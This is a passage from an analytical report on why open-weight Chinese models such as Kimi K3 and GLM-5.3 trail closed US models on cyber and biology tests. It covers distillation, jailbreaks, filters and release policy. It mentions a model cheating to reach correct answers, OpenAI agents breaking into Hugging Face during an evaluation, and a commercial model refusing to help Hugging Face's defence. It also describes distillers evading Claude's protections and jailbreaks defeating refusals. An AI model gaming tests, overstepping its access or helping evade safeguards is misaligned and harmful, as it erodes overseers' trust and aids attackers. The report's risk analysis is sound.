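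The equation also fits poorly with the gaps on CAISI's tests. CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If compute were the only difference and had the same effect as on MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5 would have needed more than 2,000 times as much compute. A difference that large is hardly plausible for two models released around the same time, since it is a large part of the increase in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Either compute matters much more on CAISI's tasks, or other differences explain much of the gap.

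The developer estimates are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI or DeepSeek uses compute more efficiently. Compared with small developers, OpenAI's models have an advantage of 0.81 in log-odds (standard error 0.69), and DeepSeek's have an advantage of 0.28 (standard error 0.22). Even a clear difference wouldn't reveal its cause, because the developer term combines the effects of data, fine-tuning, engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers.

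The compute figures for the large closed models are estimates by outsiders. Mertens and colleagues got similar overall results without these estimates, but that check leaves out most of the models that matter for comparing open-weight and closed developers. They also excluded reasoning models, which now lead on agentic tasks.

Another statistical approach is to look for traces of training data in the pattern of questions a model gets right and wrong. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 fine-tuned versions of one small model, tested on 15,361 questions. The correlation between two versions' patterns was only 0.01 higher when they shared training data. The datasets were random portions of the same collection, so differences between companies' training data might leave stronger traces. But those companies' models would also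 differ in size, architecture and post-training, any of which could affect the pattern.

### What disclosure adds

Technical reports can rule out some simple explanations. According to Singhal and colleagues, Zhipu's report on GLM-5 describes midtraining on about 1.55 trillion tokens, including 160 billion tokens of software data built from roughly 10 million pairs of reported problems and fixes. A complete lack of such training therefore can't reasonably explain the model's weaknesses. But the report doesn't explain how Zhipu selected and combined the data, and the experiments on Nemotron show that such details can matter.

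Disclosure of compute is similarly incomplete. Mertens and colleagues estimate it with the standard approximation

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Outsiders can count Kimi K3's parameters from its weights, but they can't calculate its training compute without the number of training tokens. For most closed models, they know neither number.

Developers could tell government evaluators more than they publish. If Moonshot and a closed developer each told AISI privately how much compute they had used and whether they had trained on simulated networks, AISI could probably rule out several possible causes of the gap. METR's review of the gpt-oss study shows that outside experts can examine a developer's methods under a confidentiality agreement, although the public then has to rely on the experts' account.

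Private disclosure still wouldn't reveal the size of each effect. If a closed developer said it had trained on hundreds of simulated networks and Moonshot said it hadn't, that would be a strong lead. But to learn how many of the 11.5 steps this training explained, an evaluator would need a version of the closed model without it. The developer could produce that version much more easily than an evaluator could, and wouldn't have to repeat all of the training if it had saved a copy of the model from before that stage.

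NVIDIA already has models trained with and without agent records. Running them on a cyber range would test whether such training helps with long attacks as well as with software repairs, although the smaller Nemotron model might stall too early in both versions to show a difference.

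## The dispute over distillation and Kimi K3

US officials say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. Moonshot says the model's gains came from its own architecture. The Decoder used the alleged copying to explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in cyberattacks. Moonshot's training records could settle most of this dispute, but Moonshot keeps them secret.

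### What a student can learn from outputs

To distil a model, a developer sends prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the outputs, and trains its own model (the student) to write the same text. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights to increase

log p(teacher's output | prompt),

added up over all the saved examples, where p is the probability the student gives to that output. The sum includes nothing from prompts the developer never sent or requests the provider blocked.

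A teacher model's saved outputs capture some skills better than others. The answer to a chemistry question contains the fact the student model needs, but a finished software repair leaves out the failed attempts and the error messages that ruled them out. A student trained only on finished repairs therefore gets little practice at investigating faults. Records of the teacher's reasoning and tool use supply much of what is missing, but providers try to hide the reasoning.

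Long tasks are harder to copy even with complete records. A good teacher makes few mistakes, so the student rarely sees how to recover from one. Suppose the student strays from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step and never finds its way back. Over T steps, the expected number of steps spent off the path is roughly

εT² / 2.

A student that has a 1% chance of straying at each step and never recovers would be off the path for about five steps of a 32-step task, on average, and doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple that number. A student that always recovered at the next step would be off the path for only about a third of a step. Real students fall somewhere between the two.

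A teacher model can also help a student model learn by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which lets a student model learn from its own attempts, including the bad ones. It also describes developers using Claude to write reinforcement learning tasks. "Distillation" in this dispute therefore covers more than copying final answers, and some of these methods should transfer planning ability better than others.

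The controlled experiments discussed earlier offer partial evidence. Wang and Heckel's distilled model kept its lead in mathematics, and training on agent records improved command-line work in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. A model can evidently learn some multi-step skill from records, but neither study was designed to compare a student with its teacher as tasks get longer, and neither involved cyberattacks.

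### The allegations and the replies

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. It did not list cyberattacks as a target. Anthropic linked the accounts to Moonshot through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It published totals, descriptions and an approximate example of a prompt, but no logs that outsiders could check.

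Rumours about Kimi K3 began soon after its launch in mid-July. On 21 July, Moonshot AI's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that it was a distilled model and attributed the improvement to original architectural changes. National Business Daily, which interviewed him, also reported that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had criticised the release, accepted that distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance.

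The next day, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He did not publish the information. In the same post, quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments entirely unfounded. A day later, Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers were pointing to the lack of evidence.

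In September, a joint US advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of their strategy. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say Moonshot has used American models since at least mid-2025 to improve its Kimi models in software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

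Anthropic followed on 10 September with a much larger count. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July and 151 million for Alibaba. Anthropic also said Moonshot had extracted Claude's reasoning by replaying material across sessions to get around its protections. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law.

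The only inside account so far comes from an anonymous person familiar with Moonshot, who told Reuters in November that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work. The same person said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and links part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

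### From collecting outputs to explaining a model

People at Moonshot probably collected Claude outputs on a large scale, since Anthropic, the US agencies and the anonymous source all describe something similar. These accounts may not be fully independent, because the agencies could have relied on the companies' data. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls.

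Anthropic can see which outputs left its servers, but not directly which ones Moonshot trained on. The amounts are large enough to affect a model's training. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per exchange, 23 million exchanges would yield 23 billion tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in the first stage of training, but more than twice the roughly 10 billion tokens of agent records that improved NVIDIA's small model. Moonshot may have used only part of what it collected.

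There is less evidence of distillation from Fable in particular. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities and gave up, while the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly redirected to Claude went mostly to Opus. These details don't rule out Kratsios's claim, but distillation from Opus is better documented.

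The timing of Kimi K3's development does not rule out his claim. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator who said the model was already in internal testing in April or May, before Moonshot could plausibly have distilled Fable. Even if that is right, a developer can add new training data late. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

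Some people looked for evidence in Kimi K3's own answers. After Moonshot AI launched the model, a screenshot circulated in which it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which the model called itself Claude in a significant share of answers. Training on Claude's outputs would explain this, but so would training on web pages that contain many conversations with Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly sent about 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. If so, some of the "Kimi" answers that mention Claude might have come from Claude. Greenblatt published before the weights were available, so repeating his analysis on the downloaded model would remove that doubt.

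Moonshot's explanation is also incomplete. A model with a new architecture can still be distilled, and Huang's denial that Kimi K3 is a copy of an existing model does not rule out Claude outputs in its training data. Moonshot says the new architecture makes Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. If that is equivalent to 2.5 times as much compute, the odds of answering an academic question correctly would rise by a factor of about 1.4 under Mertens and colleagues' equation. That is a useful gain, but the model's greater size and its training data presumably contributed as well.

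### The blocked-outputs explanation

The Decoder attributes Kimi K3's cyber results partly to Anthropic's classifiers, which block advanced offensive requests. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, the data would contain few examples of serious attacks, and Kimi K3 could do well on ordinary benchmarks without learning to write exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with these safeguards off, so the models' cyber scores include abilities that a distiller using the public service could hardly reach.

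This explanation assumes that Kimi K3 is further behind in cyber than in general ability. Measured in months, its lag was almost the same in both. It was a little under five months behind on Epoch's general index and, by a rough match with Opus 4.6, a little over five months behind on The Last Ones, a cyber test. Kimi K3 did trail the leading American models by 44 points on ExploitBench, but closed models improved so quickly at cyberattacks in the first half of 2026 that an ordinary lag could produce a very large score gap. There may therefore be little extra cyber weakness to explain, although ExploitBench alone might still show one.

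Zhipu's models are also a problem for the explanation. The US agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, yet CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tasks and six overall. Its successor, GLM-5.3, wrote almost as many working exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. Zhipu might have obtained cyber data elsewhere, or its distillation might have come too late to affect GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.3's result would be surprising if blocked outputs usually left distilled models weak at exploits.

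The filters may also have let a lot through. After giving up on Fable, Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6, according to Infobae, presumably because the older model was easier to exploit. Moonshot could have done the same, used another company's model, or trained on public security material. The Decoder's explanation is right only if nearly all these sources failed to supply what Anthropic blocked.

Irregular's findings on long attacks are evidence against The Decoder's explanation. Its staff thought Kimi K3 knew enough about security but was unreliable at staying on course and recovering from setbacks. On this account, Kimi K3 lacks some of the agentic reasoning skill that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted, yet has much of the offensive security knowledge that the classifiers should have withheld. The ExploitBench results fit The Decoder's explanation better, because Kimi K3 never completed a full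 exploit there.

Even if Kimi K3 does have an unusual cyber weakness, that alone would barely favour blocked outputs over other causes. Bayes' rule gives

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × P(pattern | blocked outputs) / P(pattern | other causes).

Suppose blocked outputs would produce the pattern 90% of the time and the other causes would produce it 70% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that blocked outputs were the cause should then become only 56% confident. These percentages are invented, but several other causes are likely to produce the pattern. Moonshot may have done less reinforcement learning on cyber tasks, or deliberately left attack material out of its data. The institutes may also not have found the best way to run the model.

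The tests may also be harder than general benchmarks. A few months before Kimi K3 came out, closed models, whose developers control their own filters, were still scoring zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench despite strong results on general benchmarks.

### Observations that would separate the causes

The table lists findings that would count for or against blocked outputs.

| Observation | If blocked outputs caused the weakness | If they did not |
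|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's training records | many Claude outputs, few about attacks | few Claude outputs, or many about attacks |
| Models known not to be distilled, with similar general ability | better at exploits than Kimi K3 | about as weak |
| Equally hard tasks that classifiers allow | Kimi K3 close to the closed models | Kimi K3 about as far behind |
| Repairing software flaws compared with exploiting them | much weaker at exploiting | similar lag on both |
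| Models distilled to different degrees | more distillation, more cyber weakness | no clear relationship |

Training records would be the most informative, particularly if they included prompts that Claude's classifiers had rejected. They could also show whether Moonshot had removed attack material itself, which would leave the same gap in the data as those rejections.

Outsiders can already start testing the models on tasks that classifiers allow. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra led Kimi K3 on the harder command-line problems of Terminal-Bench 4 by 25 to 49 points, depending on the scaffold. A cyber filter would have little reason to block most work of that kind. Astra is nearly two months newer than Kimi K3, and broken connections explain part of the 49-point gap, but the result suggests that Kimi K3 also falls well behind on difficult work unrelated to attacks. A fairer test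 would use tasks that the same closed models solve about as often as they solve those in ExploitBench.

Finding a comparison model is harder. K2-Horizon is a candidate because its training data is public, but a researcher would first have to check which models wrote the synthetic portion of that data. For the last row of the table, Alibaba's Qwen models would be worth testing, since Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot.

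Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could provide a rough test of whether its earlier models relied on distillation, because the company has reportedly lost much of its access to outputs from Claude and OpenAI's models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, while limits on computing power affect the large first stage of training. If K4 improved in general knowledge but stalled in coding and agentic work, that would suggest the earlier models had relied on distilled data for those skills. But the US restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres on 19 November, and Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. A slowdown in both areas could therefore result from either the lost access or the new restriction. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models would make the result even harder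 to interpret.

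## What the gap means for judging dangerous capabilities

Governments and companies have to judge how dangerous Kimi K3 and its rivals are, even though nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Claude contributed to Kimi K3. Tests with the safeguards off don't show what a malicious user could get from either an open-weight or a closed model today.

### Maximum and reachable capability

A model's maximum capability is the best it can do when testers switch off its provider's filters and give it good tools. Its reachable capability is what a particular user can get from it. A vetted security team with special access to a closed model may get close to the maximum, while an anonymous attacker has to get past refusals, filters and account bans. Anyone with enough hardware can get close to an open-weight model's maximum.

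Filters limit attackers most on long tasks, because each request adds another chance of being blocked. If a filter blocks 1% of requests and one block ends the attempt, an attack that needs 300 requests gets through about 5% of the time. A closed model that completes 60% of attacks with its filters off would complete only 3% with them on, so an open-weight model that completes 10% would be more useful to an attacker. Real attackers can rephrase a blocked request or open another account, so these figures exaggerate the protection. But even an imperfect filter could remove much of closed models' lead on long attacks, where that lead tends to be largest.

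In its July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed models as the public gets them, with their filters on. It gave each model 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which didn't state a malicious purpose. Security researchers also develop exploits as part of their normal work. An attacker could presumably avoid most refusals by leaving out the motive.

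GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much they would help anyone.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found even fewer refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. The article relays these findings from TechCrunch and doesn't describe the tasks. The two sets of results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled ordinary research more than CAISI's openly malicious requests did.

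Baptista and Chen's news report lists the extra protections Z.ai gave GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. When Irregular tested the released weights, the model refused none of its tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past the model's refusals but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs.

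Users can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A provider can patch its service when it learns of a jailbreak, so a closed model's reachable capability can fall after release, while an open-weight model's can only rise.

Filters also block legitimate requests. In July, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most downloadable models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for its defence after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Hugging Face could therefore get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it was the weaker model.

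### How long defenders have

AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders. Defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models, but AISI measured how long they took to match earlier ones. It cautioned that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

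In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 wrote nearly as many working exploits as Mythos Preview. Its weights came out in late August, between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the window for that ability was at the short end of AISI's range. GLM-5.3 remained well behind the newest closed models on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, so defenders may have longer to prepare for attacks on whole networks.

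Defenders can't use the whole lag. The time left for finding flaws and writing fixes is roughly

usable time = lag − wait for access − time to install the fixes.

With a lag of four and a half months, a defender who waits one month for access and needs three months to install fixes has about two weeks left. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shortened the wait for selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. A flaw that has been found is still dangerous on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

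Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known one. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

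### Why the forecast depends on the cause

Anyone who predicts the next lag from the past one assumes that whatever kept open-weight models behind will hold them back as much as before. The gap would close at different speeds depending on which of the causes discussed earlier is responsible.

| Main cause of the gap | What would close it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute | more chips or more efficient training | gradually, and more slowly under export controls |
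| Blocked distillation | access to the missing outputs, or other data on the same skills | within one round of post-training, or not at all while the block holds |
| Missing training tasks | building simulated networks and training on them | within one round of post-training, possibly by someone other than the developer |

The compute case is the easiest to calculate. If a developer needs R times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency) to reach a given level, and its effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it will take

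ln(R) / ln(g) years.

A tenfold shortfall in compute would take about 20 months to close if compute grew fourfold a year (both figures are invented). A new architecture 2.5 times as efficient, the gain Moonshot claims for Kimi K3, would cut this to 12 months. Forecasts based on compute therefore change fairly slowly unless someone finds a large gain in efficiency.

If the gap came from missing training tasks, there might be no warning before it closed. A developer could build the tasks in private and release a much stronger model a few months later. Someone else could fine-tune weights that are already public, and the time to prepare would end without any new release.

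The progress on exploits is weak evidence that training mattered more than compute for this skill. Kimi K3 completed no exploit on ExploitBench in July, while GLM-5.3, released the next month, succeeded in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests. But the models come from different companies and were tested in different set-ups. Comparing two models from the same company is fairer, but there is little data. Kumari reports that on an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 in none. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 12% of the time.

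Since nobody outside the companies can determine the cause, defenders should plan for the shortest window that a plausible cause allows. This may waste some money, but preparing too late leaves known flaws open to attackers who have a capable model.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence of safety

After a closed model fails a test of a dangerous task, its provider can keep monitoring how people use it. If users later find a way to make it succeed, the provider can add a filter, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model on private computers. A developer who justifies releasing weights by the model's failure on the test is therefore also predicting that future scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning won't change the result.

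Small tests can't support that prediction even for current methods. A model that fails all ten attempts at a cyber range could still have a true success rate of up to 26% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). A model with a success rate of 0.1% would fail all ten about 99% of the time, but attackers who made 10,000 attempts with it could expect about ten successes.

Evaluators can also go wrong by treating one model's failure as evidence about another. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's lack of complete exploits as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. Yet if Kimi K3 had matched GLM-5.3's 12% success rate in Anthropic's tests, its chance of failing on all 41 flaws in one attempt each would have been at most 0.5%. Kimi K3's failure was evidently a poor guide to the exploit-writing ability of GLM-5.3, which was released a month later.

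Tools can also turn a failure into a success, just as supplied papers let O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answer biology questions. Human experts search for answers better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports no known direct test of this in large models. A poor score without web access is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do with a search tool.

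Evidence from the real world is more reassuring, but there isn't much of it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, over a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't rule out attacks that victims haven't noticed or whose tools investigators can't identify, and a month is a short time for either to become known.

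### What is known about biology

A model's cyberattack ranking doesn't show how dangerous it is in biology, and AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. A model carrying out a cyberattack can run a command, see the result within seconds and try again, whereas laboratory work usually depends on a person who carries out the steps over days or weeks and may lack the skill to do them properly. Developers also apply different filters and safeguards to the two subjects.

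The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, with 12 other open-weight models on four biology tests. Experts wrote all four tests, and the models answered without tools. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Expert reference | Highest score | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33 | Kimi K3, 59 | 49 |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | Kimi K3, 48 | 38 |
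| Virology laboratory methods | 21 | GLM-5.2, 56 | 52 |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31 | Beam, 61 | 61 |

GLM-5.3, the strongest of these models on Irregular's long cyber scenarios, scored 37.5% on the advanced research problems, the same as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and ten points below Kimi K3. Three of the four tests have only about 100 questions, so each score on them has a 95% margin of error of nine or ten points, and most of the close rankings mean little. The lead over the expert references is too large to be due to chance. But the report warns that the molecular biology test, for example, doesn't show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's work.

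Reflection's November 2026 results don't measure a gap because they include no closed models. Comparisons with closed models are scarcer. In August 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss scored near or below o3 on most biology tests. In 2026, SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web. Neither comparison shows whether the gap widens when the model has to plan a long biological project. The nearest evidence is NIBench's 2026 experiment on brain scans.

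### Marginal risk

Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it doesn't.

The argument for this standard is that a release decision can change only this difference. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a second one prevents little harm and denies defenders and researchers its benefits. Z.ai made a similar argument about benefits for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced cyber defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams. Papadatos thinks claims about the defensive value of open models are overstated.

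Reflection applies the marginal standard to Beam, which it rates "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. The rating means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence and causes "no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models". This standard leaves out a model's absolute capability. On the pathogen test, Beam scored 61.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, so Beam added almost nothing to what was available on that test, but both scores are nearly twice the expert reference.

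Small additions can build up. If R₀ is the risk before the first release and Rₙ is the risk after the nth, the marginal risks add up to

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀.

The risk each release adds can be small enough to approve while the total becomes unacceptable. On CAISI's ability scale, a release 50 points above the previous best multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 1.33, and eight such releases in a row multiply them by ten. The least careful developer can also raise the baseline against which other developers' releases are judged. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, yet Reflection's comparison includes that model. A later developer could point to it as already available.

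Equal scores don't guarantee equal risk either. Reflection says Beam takes a quarter to a third as much computing power to run as many similar models. If that's right, an attacker with a fixed budget could make three to four times as many attempts with Beam.

Despite both objections, marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one release changes. But a developer or regulator also needs an absolute limit, or a baseline fixed at some past date, to notice when a series of releases, each acceptable on its own, has added up to a dangerous level of risk. OpenAI applied both an absolute and a marginal test to gpt-oss.

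### Rules on release and disclosure

Government rules cover open-weight models unevenly. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. The article also cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cyber or biology. This leaves gaps in the oversight of open-weight models, which developers can't recall once they release them.

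The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to some open-weight models. It exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them and, on request, give the EU's AI Office technical documentation that covers training. The office could learn facts about Kimi K3 or its closed rivals that outside testers can't, though it wouldn't have to publish them.

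Beam shows how hard a compute threshold can be to apply from outside, even to a fairly open developer. Reflection discloses that the model has 23.4 billion active parameters (those that process any one token) and that the first stage of training used 23.8 trillion tokens. The standard approximation gives

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

about a third of the Act's threshold. But this leaves out later stages, including four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors, which could push the total much higher.

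*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system that would base a model's openness on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, giving developers options between a closed service and a full release. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights was a small step in that direction, though a delay is useful only if the developer can still decide against releasing them when a test goes badly. Reflection arranged outside tests of Beam before release, including a cyber evaluation by Irregular. Outside testers are most useful while the developer still controls the weights and can answer questions about training.

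### What a comparison should report

Readers need enough detail to tell whether a gap comes from the models or the test, and whether it describes maximum or reachable capability. The table lists the minimum detail they need, with examples from published evaluations.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | exact weights, or the dated version of a service | Irregular used the officially released GLM-5.3 weights |
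| Hosting | who ran the model, and at what numerical precision | CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in FP8 on its own cloud servers |
| Scaffold | software, prompts, tools and reminders | ReAct, with AutoNudge on for ExploitBench |
| Budget | tokens, turns and cost per attempt | 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, about $46 with GLM-5.2 |
| Safeguard settings | filters and trained refusals, listed separately | closed models' filters off, all models' refusals intact |
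| Number of runs | attempts per task, and how many ended through technical faults | three runs of each automated biology test for Beam |
| Intervals | the range, its confidence level and the method | one success in ten attempts, 0.3% to 45%, exact 95% interval |
| Training facts | compute, data sources, filtering, distillation and practice on similar tasks | Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens in the first stage |

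Where they can, evaluators should report two scores for each closed model, one with the settings the public gets and one with filters off. For an open-weight model, they should score the model as released and again after a serious attempt to remove its refusals and improve its skills.

Reports should state the confidence level because conventions differ even within one document. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report uses standard errors for benchmark scores and 95% intervals for its ability estimates, and a 95% interval extends about twice as far on each side as one standard error.

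Evaluators should also label each training fact as something they checked, something the developer claimed, or something nobody outside the company knows. In a comparison of Kimi K3 with a closed American model, most entries on compute, data and distillation would be labeled unknown outside the company.
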